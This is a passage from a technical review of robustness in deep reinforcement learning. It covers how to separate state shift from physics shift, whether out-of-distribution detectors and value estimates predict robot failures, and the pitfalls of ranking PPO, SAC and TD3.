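A tester can separate the two causes by recording the states that an agent visits under normal and altered physics, then restarting the agent from each set of states under each kind of physics, which gives four tests.

| Starting states | Normal physics | Altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| Visited under normal physics | Baseline | Effect of the new physics |
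| Visited under altered physics | Effect of the new states | Both effects |

The restarts have to be short, because under altered physics the agent soon drifts away from familiar states. If the agent does poorly, it is also necessary to check whether the state is controllable. Training a separate agent for each physical setting, as Witty and colleagues did for edited games, would show roughly what return is possible.

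The performance difference lemma gives a more exact split. Let $g_c(s)$ be the return the agent loses through its action in state $s$ under physics $c$ if the optimal policy for that physics takes over afterwards. Let $d_c$ be the distribution of states the agent visits, and let 0 stand for normal physics. The average loss then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_c}[g_c]-\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[g_0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[g_c-g_0]}_{\text{same states, new physics}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_c}[g_c]-\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[g_c]}_{\text{new states}}.$$

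The first term is the extra loss from the agent's actions in its usual states, and the second is the extra loss from being in other states. Loss is measured relative to the best policy for the same physics, so the agent is not penalized for settings where no policy could do well. But the second term does not show whether the extra loss arises because the new states are unfamiliar or because small errors cause more loss in them.

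Measuring each state's distance to the training data would help show whether agents fail because they reach unfamiliar states or because they choose the wrong actions in familiar ones. If agents fail equally often at a given distance whatever the physics, distance explains most of the decline. If they fail more often under altered physics even at distance zero, wrong actions in familiar states must be part of the cause. For an agent trained with domain randomisation, the tester would also need to record the physics in which each training state occurred, because an agent that has often crouched deeply with a heavy body may never have done so with a light one.

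Hamed and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Packer and colleagues report returns or success rates without measuring how far the visited states are from the training distribution. Some other studies do examine the states. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) plotted the states that one walking policy visited in simulation and on the real robot, with and without disturbances. The simulated and real distributions differed in both conditions. Such a plot shows that the states shifted, but not how much of the performance loss the shift caused.

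*Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) comes closest to the question. It changed the physics during training episodes and compared which states the agents visited. The changing physics improved generalisation without widening the range of visited states, which suggests the agents had learned better actions for much the same states. By contrast, Lan and colleagues improved agents in their relay experiments by starting them in a wider range of states under unchanged physics.

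## Whether distance and uncertainty scores predict failure

Distance from the training data helps explain an agent's failures only if performance falls as distance rises. Researchers have tested this less often than whether scores can be used to detect change. A score can detect change very accurately and still predict failure poorly, because an agent may handle a new situation well or fail in a familiar one.

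Whether a state is unfamiliar and whether the agent will fail in it are separate questions. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a failure detector only on a robot's successful runs, because they expect failed runs to look unfamiliar to it. In one test, a towel-folding robot starts with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, neither of which occurred in training. The robot usually fails, but it can still fold the towel.

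### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking danger

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) produced examples of both errors. They used TQC, a descendant of SAC, to train a simulated robot arm to carry a box to a target, then froze the policy. It succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

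When the box started close to the table's edges, the arm still succeeded in 89 episodes, so these new positions were mostly harmless. When the box was 20 times as heavy, 30 episodes became critical, compared with none in the ordinary task. The 25 observed numbers do not include the box's weight, so the scene looked normal until the arm touched the box. (The arm still completed the task in 82 of these episodes. At least 12 episodes were therefore both critical and successful, so the choice of what counts as failure matters.)

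The heavy box is a change of physics, but an agent can also fail in a familiar pose under familiar physics. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained a real arm by imitation to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. With one learning method, Diffusion Policy, the arm stayed in its resting pose throughout 96 per cent of test runs. Every demonstration began in that pose, usually with a short pause before the first movement, and the policy apparently learned to hold still there. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The camera images were not entirely familiar, however, because the test room was dimmer than in the recordings. The original policies started moving in 16 of 50 runs in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

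### Warnings that come in time

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on the box task. One measured the distance to the nearest training state. The other two predicted future states and used the prediction error as the score. One of these, PEDM, used an ensemble to predict a single step ahead. They first computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a random step from a changed episode scores higher than a random step from an ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. All three detectors averaged about 0.9.

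They then checked whether the alarms came early enough to help. To find the deadline for each critical episode, they replayed it from the same start and froze the arm one step earlier each time, until the critical event no longer happened. An alarm before the deadline counted as a success. They set the alarm threshold so that 99 per cent of steps in ordinary episodes stayed below it. In the table, false alarms are the share of changed but uncritical episodes with an alarm.

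| Change | Critical episodes | Nearest state: AUROC | In time | False alarms | PEDM: AUROC | In time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 0.99 | 83% | 100% | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 0.76 | 10% | 40% | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 0.97 | 58% | 97% | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 0.83 | 92% | 86% | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 0.95 | 18% | 100% | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

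Most of these false alarms correctly identify something new, a larger box or a sphere, in episodes where nothing critical happened. A detector that responds to every larger box will raise an alarm in all 100 episodes with one, including the 48 that never became critical. The arm completed the task in only 14 of those 100 episodes, so at least 34 of the 48 still ended in failure, and alarms in those 34 would be correct if failure meant not delivering the box. The threshold also causes some false alarms. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, about 40 per cent of ordinary 50-step episodes would contain an alarm. The real share is probably lower because consecutive steps resemble each other.

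The rates for the moving box are low partly because freezing the arm, however early, could prevent only 27 of the 68 critical events. The published rates appear to be calculated over all 68, so no detector could have scored above 40 per cent. Missed events and false alarms are also not quite comparable, since an alarm in a critical episode has to meet a deadline, while a false alarm apparently counts whenever it occurs.

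### Detectors scored only on noticing a change

Most benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection report only the AUROC. Nasvytis and colleagues trained PPO and TD3 agents with random sensor or state noise. At a random moment in each test episode, they made the noise correlated over time without making it larger, and tested whether detectors flagged the change. They describe the noise levels by how much they reduced reward, which was about 1, 25 and 50 per cent. These figures come from agents trained and tested with uncorrelated noise, so they measure the strength of the noise, not the reward lost because of the switch. A detector could score perfectly on this benchmark even if the switch had no effect on the agent's reward.

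PEDM did about as well as guessing in most of these tests. The researchers' detector, DEXTER, which extracts hundreds of statistics from the last ten observations, did much better. On the pole-balancing task Cartpole, with sensor noise correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93 at the three noise levels.

In an older set of tests, which disturb the agent's actions, body mass or surroundings, larger disturbances were not always easier to detect. Each disturbance has a minor and a severe version. DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version in nine of ten comparisons, while PEDM's was higher in nine of ten. With random noise on Cartpole's actions, for example, DEXTER's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.55 and PEDM's rose from 0.66 to 0.98. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the longer stretch of data that DEXTER needs.

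*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Kanade and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's statistics with two: the average of the recent observations and their similarity to the latest one. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes, and the AUROC was usually at least as high on the tests with correlated noise. For sensor noise on Reacher, a simulated arm, the AUROC was 0.83, 0.87 and 0.82 at the three levels. Noise that reduced an agent's reward by 1 per cent was therefore about as easy to detect as noise that reduced it by 50 per cent. An operator who sees the alarm can tell that the noise has changed, but not how much reward the agent might lose.

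### Requiring unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) evaluated detectors by how well they predicted whether a robot would fail. The tests used imitation-learning policies on three simulated and two real tasks, and included runs that succeeded despite changed conditions. The paper's method, FIPER, combines two scores. The first is the error of a network trained on successful runs to copy the output of a fixed random network, which grows on unfamiliar observations. The second is the entropy of many actions sampled from the policy for the same moment. This entropy stays low when the actions form a few tight groups, even if the groups are far apart, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and rises when the actions fit no clear pattern. FIPER adds up each score over a short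 window and predicts failure only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

Averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly left unflagged gives 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The observation score alone reached 0.67 and the action score alone 0.74. Four earlier methods scored between 0.61 and 0.69, with the density score from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* at 0.69. These figures may all be slightly too high, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and type of threshold by its results on the same five tasks.

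A rule that flagged runs only if they showed both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions caught 91 per cent of failures and left 65 per cent of successful runs unflagged. With the same type of threshold, a rule that accepted either sign caught every failure but left only 5 per cent of successful runs unflagged, so almost every run had unfamiliar observations or uncertain actions at some point.

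How useful such an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. If 5 runs in 100 fail, a detector with FIPER's rates will raise about 5 correct alarms and 33 false ones, so roughly one alarm in eight is correct. If half the runs fail, nearly three in four alarms are correct.

### Value estimates as a warning

SAC agents learn to estimate how well they will do from any state, so a low estimate could warn of failure without a separate detector. Lan and colleagues recorded this estimate, $Q(s,\pi(s))$, when one SAC agent took over a robot from another. On Humanoid it averaged 103 in states where the new agent went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 in the agent's own states. On Hopper the corresponding averages were much closer together, at 337, 355 and 363.

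The rewards in the same experiment allow a rough check on these estimates. An agent that earns $r$ per step and falls after $T$ steps has a discounted return of

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, takes $r$ from the successful runs and infers $T$ from the average return of the failed ones.

| Robot | Outcome | SAC's estimate | Approximate true value |
|---|---|---|---|
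| Humanoid | Failed | 103 | 240 |
| Humanoid | Succeeded | 305 | 550 |
| Walker2d | Failed | 298 | 280 |
| Walker2d | Succeeded | 394 | 570 |
| Hopper | Failed | 337 | 350 |
| Hopper | Succeeded | 355 | 370 |

On Hopper the estimates are about right, and the gap is small because the falls come late. Failed runs earned 1,032 points on average, compared with 1,872 for successful runs, which suggests that the robot hopped for about 275 steps before falling. A reward that far ahead counts for only 6 per cent of its full value, so the fall would barely change even a perfect value estimate. This probably also explains why choosing low-valued starting states during training made little difference on Hopper, where Lan and colleagues suggest looking for other methods.

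On Humanoid, the falls come after about 60 steps, soon enough to matter. But the estimate was also little more than half the true value in the states where SAC succeeded, so it seems to drop in unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. Fujimoto and colleagues warned of overestimated values in bad states, but the average error here is an underestimate, perhaps because SAC uses the lower of two estimates.

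A fixed alarm level would not work for all takeovers. SAC's estimate averaged 145 in the states where SAC failed after taking over the humanoid from a TD3 agent, and 140 in the states where it succeeded after taking over from an SA-PPO agent. The estimates for successful and failed states also overlap within each group of takeovers. If the published spreads describe individual states and the values are roughly normal, a random successful state would have a higher estimate than a random failed one 81 per cent of the time on Humanoid and 63 per cent on Hopper.

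### Whether critics must disagree when the dynamics change

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues train several value networks, or critics, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a policy isn't ready for a real robot. They offer a proof that any change in dynamics beyond the training range changes the policy's true values by at least a proportional amount, and say that the critics' disagreement will reliably detect this.

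Let $\phi$ be the training physics and $\phi_t$ the new physics, and let $Q_\phi$ and $Q_{\phi_t}$ be the same policy's true values under each. Let $G = \lVert Q_\phi - Q_{\phi_t}\rVert$ be the largest difference between these values over all states and actions. The proof applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the training physics to $Q_{\phi_t}$. Let $D$ be the largest resulting change in $Q_{\phi_t}$.

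The first step limits $D$ from above:

$$D \le U, \qquad U = \gamma\,(L_R + L_T\lVert Q_{\phi_t}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}})\,\lVert\phi-\phi_t\rVert,$$

where $L_R$, $L_T$ and $\lVert Q_{\phi_t}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ are the fastest rates at which the reward, the dynamics and the values can change. The next step uses the triangle inequality and the fact that the Bellman equation shrinks differences by the factor $\gamma$, which together give

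$$D \le (1+\gamma)\,G.$$

Danesh and colleagues conclude that $G \ge U/(1+\gamma)$, but this doesn't follow. Both inequalities bound $D$ only from above, and the conclusion would need $D \ge U$, the reverse of the first step.

A small example shows that the conclusion is false as well as unproved. Let the state be a number between −1 and 1 and the reward be $-|s|$. Under the old physics every action leads to state 1, and under the new physics every action leads to state −1. Either way, the agent then loses 1 point per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value of state $s$ is $-|s| - 99$. With $\phi = 1$ and $\phi_t = -1$, all three rates are 1 and the claimed bound requires the two values to differ by at least 1.99, but they are equal.

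Even where the true values do change, the critics may not disagree. If their estimates have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their average squared error under the new physics is

$$\sigma^2 + (\mu - Q_{\phi_t})^2.$$

High disagreement means a large error. But if five critics all output 500 when the new value is 300, their variance is zero and their error is 200. Danesh and colleagues concede in their appendix that low disagreement doesn't prove that the physics is familiar, and that all critics could converge on the same biased estimate. These caveats are correct, and they contradict the claim that disagreement reliably detects any shift.

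The method might still work in practice. On a simulated four-legged Ant with a changed body mass, disagreement fell and return rose as training widened the range of masses over three phases. The researchers describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. Both quantities change as training proceeds, so they would be correlated even if disagreement did not predict which runs within a phase fail. On a real four-legged robot, disagreement was too high after training with up to 1 kilogram added or removed, and acceptable after training with up to 3 kilograms. The second policy then completed all its trials, including with a 3-kilogram load. These trials cannot show whether the rejected policy would have failed.

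### Distance and success on a robot arm

Cowling also compared success with distance directly. The arm had to pick up a green ball from ten standard positions, after training on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For each position, Cowling measured the distance to the nearest green ball in the training data. The two hardest positions, with success rates of 22 and 25 per cent over all runs, were 60 and 38 millimetres from the nearest ball in the smallest training set, which had 12 demonstrations. The easiest position, with a success rate of 45 per cent, was 9 millimetres away.

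Across the ten positions, the correlation between success and distance was −0.53 with 12 demonstrations and +0.15 with 200. With 200, distance varied too little to predict success, because every position was within 11 millimetres of a training example, less than half the width of the 29-millimetre ball. The balls' positions also shifted by a few millimetres between sessions.

Ten positions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.87 to +0.15 for the first and −0.53 to +0.71 for the second, so the data don't establish that the two differ. A single unusual position can also shift the result. In the hardest position, the ball was partly outside the camera's view, which could have caused failures at any distance.

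Within training sizes, the correlation between distance and success rate averaged only −0.26 (p = 0.08). Pooling all training sizes gives a stronger correlation, −0.65 over 50 combinations of position and training size, but more demonstrations both shorten the distances and improve the policy in other ways. The success rates also include the many runs in which the arm never moved, which probably had little to do with where the ball was. All the policies learned by imitation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to PPO, SAC or TD3.

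### Distance and the tolerance for error

The arm results suggest that distance helps predict failure when the test states differ by more than the task tolerates. A gripper may be unaffected 5 or 10 millimetres from a known position but affected at 60. The measured state also has to include what changed, which it did not for the heavy box, and the agent has to be competent in the training states, which the arm was not in its resting pose.

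The system $x' = 1.2x + u$, with its point of no return at 5, shows how tolerance can vary from state to state. When full braking is the right action, an agent that brakes too weakly by an amount $e$ still makes progress as long as

$$e < 1 - 0.2x.$$

The tolerance is 0.6 at $x = 2$, 0.2 at $x = 4$ and 0.02 at $x = 4.9$. For an agent trained on small $x$, distance would predict failure well here even if the agent's action error never grew, because the room for error shrinks as $x$ increases. In the stable system $x' = 0.8x + u$, where every state is recoverable, distance would predict no failures.

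More generally, suppose an agent's action error is at most $e_0$ in its training states and grows by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ from them. Its error is then at most $e_0 + Ld$, and the agent will not fail if this bound stays below the error it can tolerate in the current state and in the states that follow. A distance score measures only $d$, not $e_0$, $L$ or the tolerance. For a neural network controlling a walking robot, nobody knows $L$ precisely, and the tolerance depends on things like which foot is on the ground.

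A tester could estimate a state's tolerance by adding larger and larger errors to an agent's actions until the agent falls. In relay evaluation, that agent can be the stranger that produced the state, since it can continue from there. The deadlines that Haider and colleagues measured are a similar quantity in units of time. On average, the arm had to freeze about 10 steps before the critical event when the box started near the edge, and about 20 steps before it when the box was moving.

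Such a measure would let researchers compare failure rates at different distances among equally forgiving states. Without it, a correlation between distance and failure in the relay data would be hard to interpret, because the more distant states may also be harder.

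## How PPO, SAC and TD3 are compared

To rank algorithms by how their performance decays, a researcher has to reduce each decay curve to a number. The ranking can reverse depending on which number the researcher chooses and how they trained and tested the agents.

### Summaries of a decay curve

Suppose a tester measures the action scores of two agents at distances from 0 (the edge of the training data) to 1. Agent A's score falls in a straight line from 0.98 to 0.90, and agent B's from 0.85 to 0.82.

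| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.08 | 0.03 | B |
| Relative drop | 8.2% | 3.5% | B |
| Slope per unit of distance | −0.08 | −0.03 | B |
| Area under the curve | 0.940 | 0.835 | A |
| Distance at which the score falls below 0.92 | 0.75 | Below from the start | A |

Agent B's performance drops less than agent A's, but A performs better at every distance measured, so an operator choosing between them should take A. Drops and slopes measure how much performance an agent loses, so they favour agents that perform poorly to begin with.

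The relative drop also depends on where the scale starts. In the tasks of Pleiss and colleagues, reward begins at an action score of 0.75. On that scale, A's reward falls from 0.92 to 0.60, a loss of 35 per cent, and B's from 0.40 to 0.28, a loss of 30 per cent, so the two agents look almost equally fragile. Returns on simulated robots can be negative, so a relative drop can exceed 100 per cent. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro moved Ant agents trained with TD3 from PyBullet to MuJoCo, the average return fell from 2,012 to −1,407, a relative drop of 170 per cent.

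Percentage improvements become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained agents in tasks that never restart, then measured how much occasional random restarts helped. They reported the improvement as a percentage of the margin by which the agent without restarts beat a random policy. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, the improvement was 1,384 per cent for SAC and 9 per cent for PPO. Without restarts, none of the algorithms learned to swim reasonably well in most runs, so SAC's percentage may be high in large part because its baseline was small.

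A slope describes a steady decline well, but not a sudden drop. For a robot that either recovers or falls, the distance at which half the runs fail is more informative. But a threshold has to lie within the measured range. If the lines of A and B continued beyond distance 1, they would meet at 2.6. A threshold of 0.80 would then favour A, which would reach it at 2.25, while B would reach it at 1.67. A threshold of 0.75 would favour B.

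The area hides the decline, which is the opposite weakness to the slope's. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Ted Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024; not the Scott Fujimoto who introduced TD3) gives a hypothetical case of three agents under a steadily worsening shift. All three average a return of 10, but one stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and finishes lowest. A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting the score in the training region, the area and the score at the largest distance.

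### A control without the shift

Ted Fujimoto's group recommends running each trained agent twice with the same random seeds, once with a shift that begins halfway through and once without it. The impact of the shift is the difference in differences,

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ is the average performance in the shifted run and $C$ that in the control. In a deterministic simulator the two runs are identical until the shift, so the impact is just $T_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}$. The pairing removes the luck of the starting positions. It can't remove differences between one training run and another.

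The proposed rule then ranks algorithms by cumulative impact, the sum of these differences over all episodes, which is still an absolute drop. Over 100 episodes at distance 1, agent A would lose 8 points and agent B would lose 3, so the rule would rank B above A even though A scores higher in every episode.

The group's own Atari experiments, which compared PPO with A2C, an older on-policy algorithm, produced a similar reversal. When an attack altered every screen image after the halfway point, PPO's cumulative impact was generally equal to A2C's or worse, and Fujimoto and colleagues called A2C more robust. When attacks came at random and they forecast each agent's score instead, PPO's forecasts were higher. Without attacks, PPO also scores higher than A2C in all of these games, so it had more score to lose. The two tests differ in how often the attacks came as well as in the measure, so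 it is hard to say how much of the reversal the measure caused.

The forecasts come with 99 per cent prediction intervals, and a difference counts as significant only if the intervals don't overlap. This is a very strict test, because a prediction interval covers the scores of future episodes, which can overlap heavily even when the averages clearly differ. The agents came from a public collection of pretrained models, so the ten seeds per test probably varied the test episodes and not the training.

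### Variation between training runs

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 control tasks. They argue that researchers often report the wrong kind of spread. A standard error or confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as runs are added, but the variation between runs does not. In the transfer from MuJoCo to PyBullet, for example, SAC averaged 130 on the pendulum and TD3 averaged 112 over 100 runs each, a gap of about four standard errors. But individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 31 and 33. If the scores were roughly normal, a random SAC agent would beat a random TD3 agent only about two times in three.

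Standard deviations can mislead as well. On a task where a pendulum has to swing up, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean missed them altogether. Tanaka and Mahmood propose a range based on percentiles,

$$\frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m},$$

where $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$th percentile of performance over the runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores (or the highest and lowest observed, where the limits are unknown). Over 21 tasks that PPO, SAC and two other algorithms could all learn to some degree, this range averaged 29 per cent of the scale for PPO and 20 per cent for SAC. They measured returns during training, with 10 million steps for PPO and 1 million for SAC, so the figures don't describe unfamiliar states.

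Small samples can easily miss such failures. If 30 per cent of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is about one in six with five runs and one in 36 with ten. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the 5th percentile is also little more than the worst result when there are so few runs.

Testing only the best run favours the algorithm whose scores vary more between runs. Hamed and colleagues trained six runs per configuration and tested the best. If scores are normally distributed, the best of six lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood found average standard deviations of 13.3 per cent of the scale for PPO and 8.5 per cent for SAC in the last 100,000 training steps. With that much spread and equal means, choosing the best of six would put PPO about 6 points ahead of SAC on a 100-point scale. The real bias could be larger or smaller, because most of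 the distributions weren't normal and Hamed and colleagues trained PPO with 2,048 parallel simulators.

Variation between agents may matter even more outside the training distribution. Lan and colleagues' SAC humanoid agents performed similarly in the ordinary test, where their returns had a mean of 5,646 and a standard deviation of 234. In the relay test, however, their failure rates had a mean of 38.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points.

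That spread is hard to interpret, though, because the paper's ± figures seem to measure different things in different places. For the same agents tested over 200 steps instead of 500, the paper gives a failure rate of 32.3 per cent with a spread of only 11.1. Some of its other spreads match the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For example, a failure rate of 55.8 per cent comes with a spread of 49.6.

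The difference that ten agents per algorithm can detect depends on how much failure rates vary between agents. If the standard deviation is 30 points, comparing two groups of ten has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 38 points. If it is 11 points, the same comparison can detect a difference of about 14. SAC's lead over TD3 on Walker2d was 9 to 14 points, which is at most 1.4 standard errors with the published spreads and roughly two to three if the standard deviation is 11. SAC's lead over PPO on the same robot was 56 to 62 points, which is too large to attribute to chance in either case.

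SAC's 11 wins in 12 rows also overstate the evidence for it. Each robot's three rows use the same ten SAC agents, so the 12 rows amount to only four comparisons.

### Unequal skill, settings and test procedures

The agents in a comparison often differ in skill to begin with. PPO had a third of SAC's training steps in the relay study and ten times as many in Tanaka and Mahmood's. A tester can save copies of each agent during training and compare those that score equally in familiar states. But an agent from the middle of training has seen different states from a finished one, so matching agents by skill can make them differ more in which states they have seen.

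Default settings are another source of false rankings. Pleiss and colleagues used one library's defaults, which give the three algorithms different networks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro gave every algorithm two layers of 64 ReLU units and tuned nothing. This removes differences in architecture, but the shared network may suit one algorithm better than another. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalising activations inside the networks reduced the variation between PPO's runs, while SAC's mostly stayed the same or grew, so a ranking by reliability could depend on whether the networks use normalisation, which isn't part of either algorithm.

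The way a task encodes its state can affect performance even when the physics stays the same. In the Swimmer task without restarts, the angle of the robot's front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians in the first million steps of one TD3 run. The robot was turning through the same directions repeatedly, but the network kept receiving new angle values. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angles into a single turn, performance improved by 347 per cent for TD3 and 1,027 per cent for SAC.

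The comparison also depends on the choice of reference data. Measuring distance from each agent's own data can make identical agents look different, as in the earlier example of the two falling walkers. Plotting each agent's performance twice, once against a common scale and once against distance from its own data, would help explain why agents differ. If SAC does better than PPO on the common scale but the curves coincide on the other, SAC's advantage probably comes from having covered more states. If a gap remains on both scales, SAC also extrapolates better.

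PPO and SAC can be tested with randomly sampled actions or with the centre of their action distribution, while TD3's policy is deterministic. Suppose agent A's error is 0.02 in every action at distance 0 and 0.10 at distance 1. Sampling with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower its scores from 0.98 and 0.90 to about 0.92 and 0.88. The measured drop would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.035, even though the agent does worse at both distances.

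Sampling actions can also help. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained SAC and TD3 agents to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. TD3 always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. SAC's sampled actions produced many routes, some of which avoided it.

### The studies side by side

The table includes the main comparisons of at least two of the three algorithms.

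| Study | Algorithms | Distance or disturbance | Performance | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiss and colleagues | PPO, SAC, TD3 | Expansion level, up to 100% | Action score | None stated in the text |
| Lan and colleagues | PPO, SAC, TD3 | Other agents' states, no distance | Failure within 500 steps | SAC best in 11 of 12 rows, PPO usually worst |
| Eysenbach and Levine | SAC, TD3 | New obstacle or moved target | Performance in the altered task | SAC more robust |
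| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | SAC, TD3 | Other physics engine | Return | SAC lost less in one direction on the pendulum, both failed in the other |
| Hamed and colleagues | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC2 | Altered mass, friction and other parameters | Return | No consistent winner |
| Gu and colleagues | PPO, SAC | Noise in observations or actions | Return | Both declined, no rates given |
| Glossop | PPO, SAC | Sudden, lasting disturbances | Average score per step survived | PPO best overall |
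| *PPO vs. SAC* | PPO, SAC | Targets outside the training region | Success rate | SAC higher throughout, but lost more points |

SAC usually did better than TD3 in direct comparisons, with Hopper as the main exception. These results come from three studies that changed different things (the starting state, the task and the physics engine), so the pattern is less likely to be due to the design of any one study. However, the studies covered few tasks.

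Studies disagree on whether PPO or SAC is more robust. SAC did far better in the relay test on three robots, while tests with altered physics or disturbances favoured PPO or neither. These results can all be correct, because an algorithm may cope well with one kind of change and badly with another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a task into five parts that can change: the starting states, the observations, the way actions are carried out, the physics and the reward. In published benchmarks and the paper's own gridworld experiments with PPO, A2C and a deep Q-network, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed. The specific gridworld rankings don't carry over to robots, because a gridworld has discrete moves.

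Wibowo and colleagues also separate the immediate impact of a shift from recovery through further learning. The distinction is useful in studies where training continues after the shift, because an algorithm could lose more performance at first and still recover faster. The studies in the table froze their agents, so they measured only the immediate impact.

The relay study is the only one in the table that puts all three algorithms into unfamiliar states and lets their errors accumulate, so its result for SAC is worth explaining.

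### The entropy bonus

Lan and colleagues think SAC's lower failure rate is "probably" due to its entropy term, which promotes exploration. There is some theory behind the idea that entropy helps. Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected sum of rewards $r$ and action entropies for policy $\pi$ under physics $p$, in episodes of $T$ steps. For positive rewards, Eysenbach and Levine proved that

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \ \ge\ T \exp\left(J(\pi; p, \bar r)\right), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s, a].$$

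The left-hand side is the worst result under any altered physics $\tilde p$ in a set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$. The guarantee grows with the right-hand side, so training an agent to maximise that side protects it against the whole set. The policy's total entropy over an episode determines a minimum size for the set, so a larger entropy coefficient protects against larger changes.

This doesn't explain the relay result by itself. The reward on the right-hand side is $\bar r$, which is more pessimistic than the task reward that ordinary SAC trains on. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, which rules out deterministic simulators such as the walker's. Finally, it covers changed physics, while the relay test changes only the state.

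In the obstacle experiment, SAC succeeded because it sampled different routes during the test. That explanation doesn't fit Lan and colleagues' study well either. They define the policy as a function that outputs the best action, which suggests that they didn't sample actions during testing. If so, entropy can have helped only by changing what the agent learned.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that where many actions lead to failure, an agent has few safe choices and can collect little entropy, so training with an entropy bonus pushes it away from those states. On a pendulum and a hopper, agents trained with a higher entropy weight generally withstood larger disturbances, even when they used only the most likely action, but their return without disturbances fell as the weight rose. An agent that has learned to keep a margin of safety might also have more room to recover from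 a posture that another agent left it in.

Other experiments that vary the entropy within one algorithm support the same conclusion. Eysenbach and Levine displaced the puck after 20 steps and compared agents with different entropy coefficients. All did well without the displacement, but only the agent with the largest coefficient coped with larger displacements. This comes close to a relay test, because after the push the physics are normal and only the state is new. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot arm had to push a puck past a wall that was absent in training. Rewarding varied states helped, and rewarding varied actions helped slightly more. The study used bonuses that reduced normal performance by less than 5 per cent, so a large difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result.

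In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an entropy bonus usually increased the area under PPO's curve too, so differences in entropy reflect the agents' settings as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Replay data and skill

A replay buffer might help explain SAC's lead over PPO, but not its lead over TD3, which also has one. The buffer holds states that the current policy no longer visits, and PPO has none. In the relay study, TD3 used the same software library, network size and number of training steps as SAC, but on Humanoid it failed about as often as PPO when taking over from SAC or PPO agents.

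Giving SAC a larger replay buffer lowered its failure rate on Humanoid but raised it on Walker2d, regardless of which algorithm had trained the stranger agents. The agents with the larger buffer also had lower returns in ordinary evaluation, so the experiment changed the agents' skill as well as their training data.

The third possibility is that SAC learned the tasks better. Its average return was higher than TD3's and PPO's on every robot, if the published PPO figures for Hopper and Ant were accidentally swapped, as they appear to have been. As printed, the table lists 5,384 points for PPO on Hopper, against about 3,700 for SAC. SAC also did best in Wan and colleagues' running and walking tasks, where a robot restarts only after falling or flipping over.

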